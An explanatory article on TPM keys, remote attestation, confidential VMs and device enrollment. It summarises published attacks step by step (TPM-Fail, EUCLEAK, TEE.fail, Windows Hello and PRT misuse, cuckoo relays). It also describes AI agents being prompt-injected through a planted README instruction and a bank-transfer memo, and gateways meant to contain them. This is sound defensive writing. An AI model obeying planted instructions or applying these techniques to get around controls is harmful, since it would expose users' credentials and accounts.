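Manufacturers have released firmware updates. Servers can protect themselves against the slot flaw even if a TPM is unpatched by comparing two fields in the signed statement that match only for an outside key. For the RSA flaw, the Trusted Computing Group advises operators to switch from RSA endorsement keys to elliptic-curve ones. It also strongly recommends revoking old attestation keys after a firmware fix, because a forged key certified before the update would otherwise stay valid.

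### Using a key without copying it

Even after the broker's key has passed every check, the install script can use it if the key has no PIN and the script can read the broker's file. The script can load the key into the TPM as the broker does and send its own message to be signed. Operating systems typically control access to the TPM by account, and the script runs under the same account as the broker. The server will accept the signature because it came from the expected key in the expected TPM.

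Microsoft's Primary Refresh Token (PRT) is the best-studied example. It lets an employee log in to Windows once and then reach the company's cloud applications without logging in again. Microsoft's *What is a Primary Refresh Token?* describes how hardware protects it:

1. When a computer registers with Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, Windows creates a device key and a transport key. If the computer has a working TPM, their private halves are bound to it.
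2. When the user logs in, Windows sends Entra ID a request signed with the device key. Entra ID returns the PRT and a session key, which it has encrypted so that only the transport key can decrypt it.
3. Windows signs later requests with the session key, through the TPM. Entra ID rejects requests without a valid signature, so the PRT is useless on its own.

The PRT lasts 14 days on Windows, which keeps renewing it while the user is active. Microsoft says the TPM protects against attackers who try to steal the keys or replay the PRT.

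Around 2020 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema examined this protection in *Digging further into the Primary Refresh Token*. The session key *K* stayed in the TPM, but Windows signed each request with a temporary key, *k* = KDF(*K*, label, ctx), where the label was fixed and ctx was 24 random bytes that Windows included in the request. The TPM returned *k* to the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins, where an administrator could read it. Entra ID, then called Azure AD, did not check whether a ctx value had been used before. An attacker who stole one *k* could therefore sign new requests on another computer for as long as the PRT was valid.

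Rejecting repeated ctx values would not have solved the problem. Mollema points out that an attacker with five minutes of full access could have the TPM derive keys for a thousand different ctx values and use those keys later.

An attacker without administrator rights can do less, but can often still sign in as the user. Windows gives browsers a signed cookie containing the PRT so that users can skip the login page, and other programs in the user's session can request one too. *An Operator’s Guide to Device-Joined Hosts and the PRT Cookie* (Creel, 2025) describes this technique and notes that the cookie may include a claim that the user has passed multi-factor authentication. Pulse Security's *Primary Refresh Token Exploitation* showed in December 2025 that an attacker who has compromised an Entra-joined computer can still sign in to the company's Entra services from anywhere on the internet.

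The attack on LSASS worked partly because Windows took a usable key out of the TPM. Mollema's later article, *Borrowing Windows Hello keys for authentication and persistence*, shows that an attacker can also use a key that stays in the TPM. Windows Hello for Business lets employees log in with a PIN, face or fingerprint instead of a password, and keeps the private key in the TPM. Mollema wrote a script that opened this key through an ordinary Windows programming interface and used it to sign arbitrary data. The script did not need administrator rights, and Windows did not ask for a PIN or fingerprint because it relied on cached data.

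The attack goes as follows:

1. On their own computer, the attacker opens the Entra login page and copies its challenge. The challenge lasts five minutes and is not tied to any user or session.
2. The script on the victim's computer signs the challenge with the Windows Hello key.
3. The attacker submits the signature from their own computer and is logged in as the victim. The login satisfies even company policies that require phishing-resistant authentication.
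4. The attacker registers a device of their own, gets a PRT for it, and can add new passkeys to the victim's account.

After that, the attacker doesn't need the victim's computer, and wiping it would not remove the new passkeys. Mollema says Microsoft has not blocked the technique because it more or less follows from how the product works. Companies can check their logs for Windows Hello logins without a device identifier, which should be uncommon.

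A non-exportable key still makes an attacker's work harder, because the attacker has to run code on the machine that holds it and can get new signatures only while that code is running. How much this helps depends on what a service provides in return for a signature. An attacker who receives a token that lasts a few minutes has to keep getting new signatures, but if one signature is enough to enrol another key, the attacker needs to use the original key only once.

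### PINs, touches and rules for applications

A PIN is the simplest restriction on who can use a key. The TPM checks the PIN and limits guessing. With the settings Microsoft documents for Windows, a TPM locks after 32 failed attempts and then allows one more every ten minutes.

The install script would need the PIN to use the broker's key, but so would the broker, and nobody is there to type it in when an agent works overnight. If the broker reads the PIN from a file, the script may be able to read the same file. If the developer types it each morning, the broker has to keep either the PIN or an unlocked key for the rest of the day. The script can then try to get a signature from the broker, much as it could from ssh-agent.

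FIDO security keys normally require a touch for each signature. The signed data records whether someone touched the device (user presence) and whether the device also checked a PIN or fingerprint (user verification), so a website can require either. Malware can't touch the key, but it can submit its own request when the developer is expecting to touch it. Most security keys have no screen, so the developer can't see which program's request the touch will approve.

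An unattended agent cannot use a key that needs a touch. Ganesan says the same of passkeys, because they require a human gesture every time. OpenSSH lets users create keys on a security key that work without a touch, provided the server accepts them. The agent can then use the key while the device is plugged in, but so can an install script. Approval on a second device, such as a phone, lets the developer leave the laptop, but the agent still has to wait for the developer to respond.

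Restricting a key to particular applications suits agents better because nobody has to be present. Android reserves each key for the app that created it. Apple's keychain can limit a Secure Enclave key to programs with a particular developer's signature and the right permissions. The TPM standard doesn't distinguish between applications, so developers who want a similar rule on Windows or Linux have to put a service in front of the TPM that checks callers.

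These rules have the weaknesses of the operating-system checks they depend on. The checks cannot distinguish between scripts run by the same interpreter, and the install script can use a permitted program to make the request. A host administrator may also be able to defeat the rules without breaking the secure hardware.

### Extracting keys in the laboratory

Researchers have sometimes copied keys that were supposed to be uncopyable. Most of these attacks use side channels, which means the researchers measure how long a calculation takes, or the electromagnetic signals it gives off, and work out the key from those measurements.

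ECDSA, a widely used elliptic-curve signature scheme, is especially sensitive to this. For each signature, the hardware picks a new random number *k* and computes

*s* = *k*⁻¹(H(*m*) + *r*·*d*) mod *n*

Here *d* is the private key, H(*m*) is a hash of the message, *n* is a public constant, and *r* is a number computed from *k*. The signature consists of *r* and *s*. Anyone who learns a single *k* can solve the equation for *d*. Partial information about many values of *k* is also enough to recover *d*.

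Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019) found in *TPM-FAIL* that Intel's firmware TPM and a separate STMicroelectronics chip both signed faster when *k* began with zeros. They collected thousands of signatures, kept the fast ones, and recovered the private key with lattice reduction, a technique for solving equations whose unknowns are unusually small. On the Intel TPM, the attack worked from an ordinary user account and across a local network, where a client recovered a VPN server's key by timing about 45,000 login attempts. The STMicroelectronics chip had a security certification that explicitly covered timing attacks.

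In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) exploited the step that computes *k*⁻¹. Infineon, a major maker of secure chips, used a method whose timing depended on the number being inverted, and Roche measured the differences with an electromagnetic probe held near the chip. Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey, but Infineon's TPMs used the same code. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations.

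| Attack | Target | Attacker and access | Time | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPM-Fail | Intel firmware TPM | Same-user code | About 18 minutes to collect the signatures | Firmware update in November 2019 |
| TPM-Fail | Intel firmware TPM | Host administrator | Under 4 minutes | Same update |
| TPM-Fail | STMicroelectronics TPM | Host administrator | About 80 minutes | Updated version, which the researchers confirmed in September 2019 |
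| EUCLEAK | YubiKey 5 and other devices with Infineon's code | Someone with physical access and laboratory equipment | A few minutes with the device, then about 24 hours of analysis | YubiKey firmware 5.7, on new devices only |

Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) rated EUCLEAK as moderate because an attacker also has to know which accounts to target. Owners of older YubiKeys have to replace them to remove the flaw, as CyberInsider's *Yubico Discloses Unfixable Cryptographic Flaw on Some YubiKeys* reported. However, a team at the security company NCC Group later reproduced the attack in two weeks with equipment they had made in their laboratory, as Kondziela (2025) describes in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*. Roche still considers an affected YubiKey safer than none, since these devices mainly protect against phishing.

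More recent attacks have also required physical access to the device. Oberhansl and colleagues recovered ECDSA secrets from the electromagnetic signals of a Fairphone 4, released in 2021. They targeted software libraries running on the phone's main processor, which a TEE would share, and did not test separate secure chips. They recommend requiring critical apps to use such chips, but these have had new flaws as well. In May 2026 MITRE's *CVE-2026-6923* (2026) recorded a side-channel attack that extracts an encryption key from Nuvoton's NPCT7xx TPMs. The attack requires physical presence, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-6923* (2026) lists firmware 7.2.4.0 as the fix.

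The install script could have copied the key only by using the TPM-Fail attack on a computer without the 2019 update. It would have had to request about 15,000 signatures to do so, but it could have misused the key without copying it by requesting just one.

A thief who has the laptop can also guess the PIN and then use the key without copying it. Werling and colleagues demonstrated this in November 2026 on firmware TPMs, which store their count of wrong PINs on the computer's flash chip. Encryption stops the thief from editing the count, but the thief can save an old copy and restore it after each batch of guesses. Newer flash chips have counters that should reveal such a swap. The researchers defeated these counters in two ways. Winbond's flash chips leaked the counter's secret key when the researchers briefly disturbed their power supply, and AMD's processors did not check that the counter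 had gone up.

With low-cost hardware on the connection between the flash chip and the processor, an attacker could try about four PINs a minute on an AMD laptop. At that rate, trying every four-digit Windows Hello PIN takes 40 hours instead of 69 days, and a six-digit PIN would take up to 168 days. Microsoft responded by raising its recommended minimum from four digits to six. None of the companies involved has committed to fixing the underlying flaws.

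## Remote attestation of running software (from the 2000s)

A TPM signs the same way whether the laptop runs its usual operating system or one that an attacker has modified. Remote attestation addresses this by producing a signed report of the software a machine started, which another party can check. For example, a company's token service could require such a report before issuing a publishing token to the credential broker on the developer's laptop.

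### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages: its firmware loads a bootloader, and the bootloader loads the kernel. In measured boot, each stage computes a hash of the next one, called a measurement, and sends it to the TPM before running it. The TPM combines the measurements in Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). The boot registers start at a fixed value, usually zero, when the machine powers on. Software cannot write a value of its choice into them and can only extend them:

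PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || joins two values end to end. Let *b* be the hash of the genuine bootloader and *k* the hash of the genuine kernel.

1. The firmware measures the bootloader, and the register becomes PCR₁ = H(0 || *b*).
2. The bootloader measures the kernel, and the register becomes PCR₂ = H(PCR₁ || *k*).

Anyone who knows *b* and *k* can compute PCR₂ and compare it with the register. Measuring the kernel first would give a different value, H(H(0 || *k*) || *b*).

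If an attacker installs a hostile bootloader with the hash *b*′, the firmware records *b*′ before the hostile code runs, so the register already holds H(0 || *b*′). The bootloader can then send any value *x* in place of the kernel's hash. But to hide itself, it needs an *x* for which H(H(0 || *b*′) || *x*) = PCR₂, and nobody knows a practical way to find one. It also cannot erase *b*′, because only a restart clears the register, and the firmware then measures the bootloader again.

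The chain depends on the first piece of firmware, which runs before anything can measure it. An attacker who changes that code can make it record *b* for any bootloader.

### Quotes, and who checks them

A quote is the TPM's signature over the current PCR values and a nonce (Parno, *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform*, 2008). The nonce stops a compromised laptop from replaying a quote from before it was compromised. The laptop normally also sends a log of the individual measurements. The verifier applies the formula above to the log, checks that the result matches the signed PCR values, and compares each measurement with a list of known software. The list needs constant upkeep because every firmware or kernel update brings new hashes.

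RFC 9334, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2023, names the parties. The attester produces the evidence, the verifier checks it, and the relying party acts on the result. In the example, the laptop is the attester and the token service is the relying party. The verifier could be a separate server that the company uses to manage its computers, but Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that the relying party can also do the checking itself. A relying party that uses somebody else's verifier has to trust that verifier's answer.

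The token service could use the quote to check whether the laptop had started the expected firmware, bootloader and kernel. The quote would not reveal the install script, which starts hours later as an ordinary program and does not change the boot registers. Linux can also measure program files as they are opened, but the verifier would need to recognize every file, and a developer's machine runs new code all day.

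### Confidential-computing reports

Attestation is more informative when the machine runs only a few programs chosen in advance. The company could move the credential broker from the laptop to a confidential virtual machine (VM) in the cloud. The processor encrypts such a VM's memory with a key that is inaccessible to the hypervisor, the software the cloud provider uses to run its customers' VMs.

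*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how AMD's version reports what a VM contains. A security processor on the same chip loads the VM's initial memory one page at a time. For each page, it computes a new SHA-384 digest from the previous digest, a hash of the page's contents, and the page's address, type and permissions. This is the same construction as a PCR, so changing any measured byte or the loading order changes the final digest. In a typical setup, the digest covers the VM's firmware, kernel, startup files, kernel settings and initial processor state.

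The running VM can then request a report of about one kilobyte. It contains the digest, the versions of AMD's firmware, usually an identifier for the chip, and 64 bytes that the VM fills in, for instance with the verifier's nonce. The security processor signs the report with a key derived from secrets in the chip and the firmware version. The verifier checks that the key's certificate leads back to AMD and has not been revoked, that the digest and the 64 bytes match the expected values, that debugging is off, and that the firmware is recent enough.

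Asad and colleagues point out that computing the expected digest in advance requires every component to build to exactly the same bytes each time, and that a timestamp in one binary is enough to change the digest.

| System | What the report measures | Where the signature leads | Whom the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | The VM's initial memory and processor state | AMD | AMD, and whoever has physical access to the server |
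| Intel TDX | The VM's initial contents, plus registers that software extends as the VM starts | Intel | Intel, and whoever has physical access to the server |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | The image of an isolated VM | AWS | AWS |

Cloud providers add their own layers. On Azure, Intel's main measurement covers a layer of Microsoft software beneath the customer's operating system, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a comparison by an engineer who builds on these systems. That layer manages a virtual TPM, which holds the customer's own boot measurements. The comparison calls Nitro the simplest to verify, with one signed document and one chain of certificates, but Nitro lacks the kind of memory encryption that Intel and AMD provide and does not protect against an AWS insider with physical access.

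### Releasing a key to a measured machine

A report becomes useful for authentication when a service gives something valuable only to a machine with the right measurement. The broker could start without any secrets and obtain its npm credentials like this:

1. The company stores the credentials with a key-management service and tells it which measurement to accept.
2. The broker's VM starts, generates a key pair in its encrypted memory, and asks the service for a nonce.
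3. The VM requests a report and puts a hash of the nonce and its new public key in the 64-byte field.
4. The service checks the report, compares the measurement with its rule, and encrypts the credentials with that public key.
5. The VM decrypts them with the private key, which has never left its memory.

If an administrator at the cloud provider starts an altered broker, the broker's measurement will be different, so it won't receive credentials. According to *Trust Is the Next Bottleneck* (2026), a conference talk that argues for attesting AI agents, AWS's key-management service and Google's Confidential Space both release secrets based on attestation.

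Every update to the broker changes its measurement, so somebody has to change the rule too. To avoid this, AMD lets the owner sign the expected measurement before launch. The report includes a hash of the owner's key, so the rule can list an approved signer instead of every approved version.

Attestation authenticates the broker to the key-management service, but the broker still has to authenticate its own callers. If the tool service on the laptop authenticates to the broker with a token from a local file, the install script can read that file and send the same request, and the attested broker will answer it.

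### What a measurement leaves out

A measurement identifies code as it was when it loaded. Asad and colleagues stress that it does not show how the code will behave. The hardware will accurately report a backdoored image, and the verifier has to know that the image is bad. The SEV-SNP digest also leaves out whatever the VM loads later from a disk or the network, unless the measured software checks it. The digest stays the same if an attacker exploits a bug in the broker after launch.

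The host gives each VM hardware descriptions called ACPI tables, which contain small programs that the VM's kernel runs. The comparison of cloud providers describes an attack, BadAML, that uses these programs to read and write the VM's private memory. It also reports that Google publishes no signed reference values for the tables, so customers have nothing official to compare them with.

Attestation has a more basic problem with agents, because an agent's behaviour depends on text that no measurement covers. The coding agent on the laptop could match its developer's release byte for byte and still follow the instruction planted in the README. Its model also usually runs on the provider's servers, so measuring the local program would not identify the model.

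Attestation does not stop a legitimate agent from being prompt-injected. *Trust Is the Next Bottleneck* concedes this in an appendix to its slides but contradicts it in the talk. The talk describes an incident in which text in the memo field of a €0.01 bank transfer hijacked a banking agent, and claims that an attested version of the system would have made this impossible because the "context path" was sealed. Sealing the path keeps outsiders from changing the memo on its way to the agent, but in this incident the attacker wrote the memo.

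### The cuckoo attack

A genuine, fresh report can also come from the wrong machine. Parno called this the cuckoo attack, and it goes as follows:

1. A verifier asks a compromised laptop for its TPM's certificate and a quote over a new nonce.
2. Malware on the laptop forwards the request to another computer, which has a genuine TPM and runs approved software.
3. That computer returns its certificate and a quote over the nonce.
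4. The malware passes them on as the laptop's own, and the verifier accepts them.

The attack works because, as with key attestation, the certificate identifies a TPM and not a computer. In Parno's formal model, the flaw is a single axiom, the assumption that a computer correctly reports which TPM it contains.

Parno considered catching the relay by timing the reply, since a distant computer should take longer to answer. But a TPM of the time needed half a second or more to sign, long enough for light to circle the earth about four times. Cutting the laptop's network connection would not be enough either, because an attacker with physical possession of a TPM might extract its private key and give it to the malware, which could then imitate the TPM offline.

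The remedy is to learn the right TPM's identity from a source the malware does not control. Parno suggested that manufacturers print a hash of that identity on the case as a barcode, for the user to photograph with a phone. Companies can instead use the record of their TPMs that they already need for key attestation.

The usual defence in confidential computing is to tie the report to the connection. The VM puts a hash of its TLS public key (the key that identifies it in an encrypted web connection) in the report's 64-byte field. A machine in the middle can still forward the report and the traffic, but it cannot read the traffic without the VM's private key.

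That protection lasts only as long as the private key stays secret. In March 2026, CVEFeed's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026) listed a flaw in Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in confidential VMs. Cocos AI tied its attestation reports to a temporary TLS key but not to the specific connection, so an attacker who extracted the key could redirect a client to another machine. An Internet-Draft on the IETF (2026) site covers the same flaw and suggests that the problem may go beyond one product, warning that a report sent during the TLS handshake may never be enough by itself to protect the data that follows. One alternative is to attest after the handshake, when both sides share secrets unique to that connection.

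Sakurai argues that if the protocol is well designed, an attacker could get the key only through physical access to the machine. But this argument leaves out bugs in the attested program, which are a common way for keys to leak.

The client also cannot tell which machine is at the other end, even if the report is tied to the connection. If a provider runs two VMs from the same image, their measurements are identical, and an attacker on the network may be able to redirect the client from one to the other. This is harmless if both machines are sound, but serious if the attacker owns one of them and can open its case.

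### TEE.fail and the memory bus

In September and October 2025, three research projects demonstrated attacks that require physical access to a server. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot and gives access to the traffic between processor and memory. Intel (2025) describes the first two, WireTap and Battering RAM. WireTap recorded encrypted memory traffic and built a dictionary for decoding it. Battering RAM redirected memory addresses to read and write protected memory. Both worked on servers with the older DDR4 memory and could be used to steal attestation keys for SGX, Intel's system for protecting individual programs. The test-equipment maker Keysight (2025) reports that Battering RAM also falsified attestation for AMD's confidential VMs.

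TEE.fail extended the approach to DDR5, the memory in current servers. In a conference poster, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) reported that their equipment cost under $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier work. They built the interposer with tweezers and a simple soldering iron, and recorded the traffic with an outdated, second-hand logic analyser.

The attack on Intel's processors exploits their deterministic memory encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Intel chose this method to protect very large memories quickly.

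1. The researchers modified the server's operating system so that it placed the memory of an Intel signing program on the module they were watching, and so that they could control when the program ran.
2. They had the program make an ECDSA signature. During the calculation, it looked up entries in a table according to successive bits of the secret random number *k*.
3. They matched the ciphertexts on the memory bus with those of the table entries, which told them which entries the program had used and therefore the value of *k*.
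4. With *k* and the signature, they solved the ECDSA equation for the private key.

The researchers needed only one signature to recover this key, which Intel certifies and which attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on. They could then sign reports with any contents, even though the server they had taken the key from was fully patched and had Intel's highest trust status. According to the comparison of cloud providers, they forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and Intel's standard checks accepted it at the highest trust status.

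An attacker can forge reports without access to the victim's server, because a key extracted from a single machine they own can sign reports anywhere. If the key-management service in the earlier example checked only Intel's signature and the measurement, an attacker could forge a report with the broker's measurement and their own public key, and the service would send them the npm credentials.

The team tried the attack on BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions, and showed that a dishonest operator could extract secrets and profit from seeing other people's transactions early. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, a cuckoo attack on a graphics processor, and ran AI workloads with no protection while passing NVIDIA's checks. On AMD's newest servers, they recovered a signing key from a program inside a confidential VM. This broke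 the VM's confidentiality but is a lesser result than stealing the key that signs AMD's reports.

TEE.fail requires control of the operating system as well as physical access, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025). Someone who owns the server has both. The attack takes three minutes according to Schneier's post and about 15 according to the comparison of cloud providers, and either is short enough for a brief visit to a server room.

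In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated that physical attacks of this type were out of scope. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors. Intel advises relying parties to check how well the machines they trust are physically protected.

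### Proving where a machine is

An ordinary attestation report does not show where the server is. Google, for instance, publishes the firmware that its confidential VMs use, and one engineer points out that anyone can run it on a TDX server in a basement and get a report that looks just like one from Google's data centre.

In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, the organization that runs a server signs a certificate for the unique identifier of its processor. The verifier checks the manufacturer's report as usual, then compares the identifier in the report with the one in the certificate. A stolen Intel key does not help an attacker pass this check, because Intel's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests.

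Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements work in a similar way for Intel processors, and AMD lets registered cloud providers sign reports with their own keys. Proof of Cloud, an alliance of several organizations, keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. Before adding a machine, it uses checks such as physical inspections by members. All of these approaches require trust in whoever guards the building as well as in the hardware.

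Guards do not stop an attack that needs only software. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret for attestation from AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of servers with SEV-SNP. AMD derives a different signing key for each firmware version by hashing the root secret repeatedly, with fewer hashes for newer versions. Since nobody can run a hash backwards, a break of old firmware should not expose the keys of newer firmware. Shen and Qin got around this in two stages:

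1. The security processor's built-in boot code, which no update can change, has a flaw in the way it decrypts firmware. AMD had disclosed the flaw in 2021, and the researchers used it to run their own code on the processor.
2. AMD had blocked software from reading the fuses that store the root secret but had not properly blocked writing to them. By changing fuses, the researchers recovered the secret.

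They could then forge reports for any firmware version, so requiring the latest version would not protect a verifier. The attacker needs administrator control of the server and the ability to rewrite its firmware, but SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand an attacker with that access. An ownership certificate would not help if the attacker administers the certified server. AMD replied in April 2026 that its internal expert saw no need for action, because the attack depended on a previously disclosed vulnerability.

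### Attesting agents and their gateways

Several proposals would apply attestation to AI agents. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes extending OpenID Connect, the protocol behind many "log in with" buttons. It would require an agent's identity token to include the agent's type, model, provider and running instance. It also recommends an `agent_attestation` field, which could hold a TPM quote, an Intel SGX quote or a general-purpose attestation token. The receiving service would check the signature, nonce, time and measurements.

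This would give services a common place to look for the evidence, but the proposal does not specify which software the measurements must cover. Evidence about an agent's host could therefore accompany a claim about its model that the evidence does not support. The proposal also does not define a link between the evidence and the agent's connection, which a service would need to detect a cuckoo attack.

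Confidential MCP attests the gateway between an agent and its tools instead of the agent. Siddique (2026), in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, describes an open-source version called cMCP:

1. The gateway runs in a confidential VM, and its attestation includes a hash of the policy it enforces.
2. The agent sends its tool calls to the gateway, which allows each call, blocks it or removes part of it.
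3. The gateway records each decision in a tamper-evident log and produces a signed summary, by default once per session.

An auditor can then confirm which policy handled a call without trusting the company that runs the gateway. An ordinary log can't offer this assurance, because an administrator could have edited it. As of July 2026, cMCP was a developer preview. Its verifier had checked genuine AMD and Intel reports, but the evidence did not yet cover the tool servers behind the gateway. Siddique also acknowledges that cMCP does not protect against TEE.fail.

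Attesting the gateway does not identify its callers. If the install script can reach the gateway with the agent's credentials, the log will contain an accurate, signed record of the script's request. A call prompted by planted text will also pass if the policy permits it. Running the agent in a confidential VM would separate it from the laptop's other programs, but the install script would also run inside that VM because the agent starts it.

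*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) uses "attestation" in a different sense. The operator of an MCP server publishes a short document stating the server's identity and the sensitivity of the data it may handle, and an approved signer signs it offline. Before using the server, the agent's host checks the signature against its own list of trusted keys, and it allows only tools on a list that the host's operator has approved.

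The strict mode's name, "enclaved", refers to a policy of refusing servers by default, and no secure hardware takes any measurements. The document shows that a trusted signer vouched for the server, but not what code the server is running now. The check also runs in the reverse direction, since the agent's host checks the server and the server receives no information about its caller.

The list of approved tools is probably the more useful half, since it limits what an agent can do after reading planted text. Metere had a language model generate 27,025 tool names to get past the list and 14,378 forged documents, and the software rejected all of them. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the software accepts only exact names and valid signatures, and the model had no signing key. Metere's test suite was more informative when it exposed a weakness in an earlier version, which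 did not check whether a document belonged to the server presenting it.

The current version can tie a document to a host name, and over the internet a TLS certificate shows that the server controls that name. On the laptop, the name would be `localhost` and the document is a public file, so an install script that took over the tool service's port could present a copy and pass the check. Metere's threat model excludes attackers who are already on the host.

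## Device enrollment and pairing (from the 2010s)

Key attestation and boot reports identify a piece of hardware, but the company still needs its own record of whose laptop contains it. Device enrollment is the one-time procedure that creates this record. It is usually called pairing when the user approves the device directly, as with new wireless headphones.

### The steps of enrollment

Suppose the company's token service issues npm publishing tokens only to laptops it has enrolled. For the developer's laptop, enrollment goes like this:

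1. The laptop creates a key pair, preferably in secure hardware.
2. It proves possession of the private key by signing a message from the service. Otherwise a device could register a public key that belongs to another machine.
3. It shows evidence about itself, such as a serial number, a TPM's attestation or a password that an administrator supplied.
4. An administrator, the user or an automatic rule approves the request.
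5. The service registers the public key under the laptop's name, with limits on what the laptop may do.
6. The service issues a credential, usually a certificate or a token, for the laptop to present from then on.
7. The service later rotates the credential (replaces it with a new one), or revokes it if someone loses the laptop.

Afterwards, the laptop authenticates by challenge-response, and the service checks each signature with the registered public key. A valid signature identifies the developer's laptop only if the right key was registered under that name in step 5. An attacker who gets their own key registered as the developer's laptop will pass every later check, and better hardware or shorter-lived tokens will not reveal the wrong key.

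The service has no key for a new device yet, so steps 3 and 4 have to rely on something that already exists, such as a purchase record, a shared password or a person's judgment.

### Google's device inventory

Google's BeyondCorp was one of the first large systems to rely on enrolled devices. According to *BeyondCorp: A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, the project began after Operation Aurora, a 2009 cyberattack. Companies at the time generally trusted any computer inside the office network. Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues (2016) describe how Google stopped trusting networks and decided each access request based on the device, its condition and its user.

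At Google, every internal application has a minimum trust tier, and software continually works out the highest tier each device may reach. To qualify for a high tier, a laptop might need an encrypted disk, the latest security patches, working management software and consistent records. A laptop that lacks a critical patch might be able to reach only the services that would fix it, and one reported stolen can reach nothing. Google gives its most trusted devices the shortest-lived credentials because those devices can open the most sensitive data.

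All this depends on an inventory, which by 2016 drew on more than 15 sources and took in about three million changes a day. The sources often had no identifier in common, so Google's software had to match records that described the same device. For the same laptop, one database might hold the serial number, another the hard drive's number, and the certificate authority (the service that issues certificates) only a fingerprint of the certificate.

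Google gave each device a certificate as its lasting identifier, though the certificate alone is never enough for access. If the certificate changes, the inventory treats the laptop as a new device. If the same certificate appears on a second machine, the software detects that the other identifiers don't match and lowers the trust tier. This gives some protection against a copied key, although a thief could try to imitate the other identifiers too.

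Osborn and colleagues found that data quality was a persistent problem. Staff mistyped serial numbers, and repairs moved parts from one computer to another. A single record could describe two laptops, and someone might have to read the serial number off a motherboard to separate them. These errors mostly locked employees out.

The inventory describes devices, so it offers little protection against the install script, which runs on an enrolled, encrypted and fully patched laptop. If the script can use the laptop's certificate, its requests come from a device in good standing.

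### Enrollment with a shared secret

Many companies issue device certificates through the Simple Certificate Enrolment Protocol (SCEP), originally designed for network routers. A company's device management service sends a laptop the address of a certificate authority and a secret called the challenge password. The laptop creates a key pair and sends a certificate request containing the password to the certificate authority, which issues the certificate.

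The password is the only evidence about the device. If the install script finds a password that still works, it can request a certificate for a key on the thief's computer, and the company may issue one that identifies that computer as the developer's laptop. The certificate authority also can't verify whether the key is in a TPM or an ordinary file.

The protocol was a draft for more than twenty years before the IETF published *Simple Certificate Enrolment Protocol* in 2020. It recommends a long random secret that expires soon and works for only one certificate, so that a second request with the same secret signals a breach. If a thief's request arrives first, the second request comes from the real laptop, and the breach may already have succeeded by then.

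Renewal has a different weakness. The laptop signs a renewal request with its old key but does not have to prove that it holds the new one. A dishonest client can therefore obtain a certificate in its own name for someone else's key. The specification leaves open whether this causes problems in practice.

SecureW2's *Why SCEP Without Attestation Is a Security Gap* lists SCEP as the default in Microsoft Intune, Jamf and most other device management products. SecureW2 sells certificate services, so it has an interest in the comparison, but its description of the weakness matches the specification.

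### Enrollment with hardware attestation

The newer approach adapts ACME, the protocol that websites use to get certificates automatically. To get a certificate, a website proves that it controls its domain name. *Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME) Device Attestation Extension* (Weeks, Mallaya and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a device instead prove its identity with an attestation from its hardware or operating system. For a TPM, this is the key attestation described earlier. The proposal also covers Android, Chrome OS and Apple devices.

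The specification is still a draft. The IETF's *Review request* (2026) shows that the group that approves internet standards was evaluating it in June, and the tenth revision is dated 10 August. Apple nonetheless announced support for iPhones, iPads and Apple TVs in 2022 and later added Macs with Apple's own chips. Apple now calls ACME the modern alternative to SCEP and requires it for certificates that rely on Managed Device Attestation, its system for company-managed devices.

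Whiteman (2022), in *Discover Managed Device Attestation*, explained how Apple's version works:

1. The device management service tells the device which kind of key to create and where to request a certificate. It includes a client identifier, which typically serves as a ticket for a single certificate.
2. The device generates a key pair whose private half only its Secure Enclave can use.
3. The company's certificate server sends a nonce.
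4. The device requests an attestation from Apple's servers, which have access to manufacturing records and a catalogue of operating systems. Apple returns a certificate containing the device's new public key, a hash of the nonce and properties such as the serial number.
5. The device sends the attestation to the company's server with the client identifier and a request for an ordinary certificate.
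6. The server checks that nobody has used the client identifier before, that Apple issued the attestation, that both the attestation and the request contain the same public key, and that the nonce matches. It then evaluates the properties.
7. The server issues the certificate, and the device uses it to connect to the company's services.

The matching public keys in step 6 prevent a compromised device from presenting another device's attestation as its own. Apple also lets a management service request an attestation without this link. Whiteman warned that such an attestation shows only that "A device exists with these properties". A different device could have sent it, as in the cuckoo attack.

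Apple includes several security settings in a Mac's attestation, such as whether secure boot is on and whether the Mac allows third-party kernel extensions. For personal devices enrolled under Apple's privacy rules, Apple leaves out the serial number and the other hardware identifier. The company managing the device can then confirm that it is a genuine Apple device, but not which one.

#### Genuine hardware in the wrong hands

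A genuine attestation does not show who owns the device, and an attacker can buy a Mac. Apple's *Deploy Managed Device Attestation* therefore describes two common conditions for issuing a certificate: the device is already in the company's Apple account, or a user has logged in to authorize its enrollment. The first depends on the purchase records, and the second on the user not being deceived.

Weeks and colleagues recommend that a company's server also require a credential it issued beforehand. So a shared secret often remains part of the process, but a thief gains less by stealing it. If the server accepts only serial numbers from its inventory, the thief also needs a listed device. If it accepts any genuine Mac, the secret and a new Mac may be enough.

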